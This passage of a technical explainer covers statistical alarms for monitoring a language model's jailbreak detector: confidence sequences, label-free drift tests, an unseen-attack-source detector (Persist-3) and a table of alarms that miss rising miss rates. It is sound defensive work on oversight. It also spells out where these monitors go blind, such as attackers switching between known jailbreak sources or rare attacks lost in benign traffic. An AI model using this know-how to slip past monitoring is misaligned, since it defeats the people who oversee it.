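If each limit has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. This holds even if the traffic keeps changing and the labels arrive late or in batches. The tolerance lets the operator ignore changes that hardly affect the error rate.

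However, the guarantee concerns the average error rate since deployment, not the current one. If the FNR is 10% for 40 weeks and then jumps to 50%, the average takes 14 more weeks to exceed 20%, even with perfect labels and the same number of attacks each week. The remedy is to start a new test every week and respond to the first alarm from any of them. This will eventually produce a false alarm, but if each test has a 1% chance of ever giving one, the average wait for the first is at least 100 weeks. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) proposes a related method and finds that it detects larger rises in the error rate sooner on average.

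Confidence sequences are less useful when attacks are rare. They need outcomes with a known maximum, and a label from the low-score stratum can represent 1,414 exchanges, so allowing for such large weights makes the intervals very wide. They are better suited to monitoring the share of flagged exchanges that are benign, where every label has the same weight.

### Comparing batches of traffic without labels

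Operators often lack labels when they need to detect a change, as *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) points out, so many alarms use only the inputs. *Failing Loudly* (2018) studies the usual approach, which is to compress each input to a few numbers and then use a two-sample test to check whether recent inputs could have come from the same distribution as a reference set.

A simple version calculates the difference between the two sets, then repeatedly shuffles them together, splits them again and recalculates the difference. If only 1% of the shuffles give a difference at least as large as the original, the p-value is about 0.01. When nothing has changed, an alarm set to sound at p-values below 0.05 will sound at most 5% of the time. This limit applies to a single test, so the operator still has to allow for repeated checks.

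*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, applies this idea to a language model's internal signals. The test adapts to the data to find the features that differ most between a batch of prompts and an attack-free reference set. It returns these features and an anomaly score, and it needs no examples of attacks. On the llama3-jailbreaks dataset, it detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests.

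The paper names dilution by benign traffic as a central difficulty. Suppose, for example, that attacks average three standard deviations higher than benign prompts on some feature. To detect them 90% of the time with a 5% false-alarm rate, a simple test of the average needs a batch of about 95 prompts if 10% are attacks, and about 950,000 if 0.1% are. A test that sensitive would also react to a shift of 0.003 standard deviations in the benign average, which a school holiday could easily cause.

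An attack-free reference set is also hard to obtain, since even WildChat contained jailbreaks. If the reference set includes attacks like those in the new batch, in the same proportion, the test cannot detect them.

A classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones, like those used to compute importance weights, can also help detect drift. *Debugging AI With Adversarial Validation*, a practitioner's guide, gives an AUROC of 0.60 as an example of a value that suggests drift, but warns that a lower value does not rule it out. This warning is essential when attacks are rare. If a new attack makes up 0.1% of the new traffic and the rest is unchanged, a classifier that recognises every such attack still has an AUROC of only 0.5005.

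Many changes that these methods detect are harmless. *Test for non-negligible adverse shifts* (2021) criticises ordinary tests for reacting to minor differences when a model still predicts well. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues try to detect only harmful changes by training a second model to predict the first one's errors. Their alarm uses a confidence sequence to track how many inputs have a high predicted error. In tests on data such as house prices and bicycle rentals, even poor error predictions separated large errors from small ones fairly well.

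Their false-alarm guarantee assumes that inputs with a wrongly high predicted error do not become more common, which nobody can check without labels. The guarantee also does not cover missed alarms. If the second model mistakes new jailbreaks for ordinary requests, the predicted error stays low while the FNR rises.

### An alarm for unseen kinds of attack

*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* asks whether recent attacks could have come from any attack method already known. For each known source k, it measures how far a prompt's internal signals are from that source's typical values. It then compares this distance with those of n stored prompts from the source:

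p-value for source k = (1 + number of stored prompts at least as far away) / (n + 1)

This is the same ranking argument used to set a threshold from benign scores. A low p-value means the prompt is unusual for that source. But an ordinary AutoDAN prompt may look very unusual compared with PAIR prompts, so a low p-value for one source does not suggest that the prompt came from a new one.

The paper's main detector, Persist-3, combines the p-values in three steps:

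1. For each known source, average −log(p-value) over the last ten prompts.
2. Take the lowest average, which belongs to the source that fits best.
3. Sound the alarm if this value stays above a threshold for three prompts in a row.

For prompts from a known source, the average against that source should be about 1. The main test used a threshold of 2.556, which corresponds to a typical p-value of about 0.08 even for the best-fitting source.

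When prompts come from a known source, the chance of a false alarm at any given time falls exponentially as the threshold rises above the usual average. If a new source's average exceeds the threshold when compared with every known source, the chance of detecting it approaches 1 as the window grows. These results assume that prompts from the same source are independent. They do not guarantee a particular false-alarm rate, because the researchers chose the threshold from validation data.

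The main test used eleven attack sources and four language models, and left out one source at a time. Each test stream contained 1,000 attacks and switched to the unseen source halfway. Persist-3 detected the new source in 45.8% of streams. A second detector, which accumulates evidence over the whole stream, detected it in 64.8%. Neither gave a false alarm on any of 1,835 streams from a single known source. Persist-3's lack of false alarms was partly luck, because it gave ten in 2,425 such streams on another split of the same data. On that split, it detected 41.4% of new sources.

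Most of the missed sources resembled a known one. Across the eleven sources, the correlation between detection rate and distance from the nearest known source was 0.98. The paper also proves that a new source cannot be detected from its p-values if they have the same distribution as those of a known source, however long the stream.

The alarm would be much harder to use on live traffic than on the test streams, which contained only attacks. Benign prompts would probably look unlike every known attack source and set off the alarm constantly. The operator could run the alarm only on prompts that a jailbreak detector flags, but this would exclude any attack family the detector always misses. Live traffic also mixes attacks from different users. When test streams switched between known sources every five prompts, Persist-3 sounded an alarm on 61% of them, even though no source was new.

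The alarm is also designed not to go off when attackers switch from one known source to another. If AutoDAN and SAA were both known and every attacker switched from AutoDAN to SAA, MTK's FNR on Llama 2 would rise fourteenfold, and the alarm, working as designed, would not go off.

### Different error rates behind the same alarm

Even when an alarm is correct, the error rates remain unknown. Suppose the operator handles 2.5 million exchanges a week and sets an alarm for an unusual number of flags. The first row of the table shows a normal week, with a quarter of the monthly attacks from the earlier example. The other rows show possible changes.

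| Week | Flags | False positives | Caught attacks | Missed attacks | FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1,250 | 750 | 500 | 485 | 0.03% | 49% |
| More benign prompts that resemble attacks | 2,500 | 2,000 | 500 | 485 | 0.08% | 49% |
| More attacks, same mix | 2,500 | 750 | 1,750 | 1,698 | 0.03% | 49% |
| More attacks that are easy to detect | 2,500 | 750 | 1,750 | 485 | 0.03% | 22% |
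| 1,500 new attacks with low scores | 1,250 | 750 | 500 | 1,985 | 0.03% | 80% |

The alarm sounds in the three weeks with 2,500 flags. The FPR has more than doubled in one of them, neither error rate has changed in another, and the FNR has fallen in the third. The alarm does not sound in the last week, when the FNR rises to 80%.

Labelling a few hundred flagged exchanges after an alarm would show whether false positives or caught attacks had increased. It would not separate the third row from the fourth, which differ only in missed attacks. In the silent week, which is harder still to identify, the regular sample of 1,750 low-score exchanges would have a 71% chance of including at least one attack, compared with 16% in a normal week. If reviewers find one, they should label more low-score exchanges straight away, since waiting for the next three weekly samples would let the new attack spread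 for most of a month.
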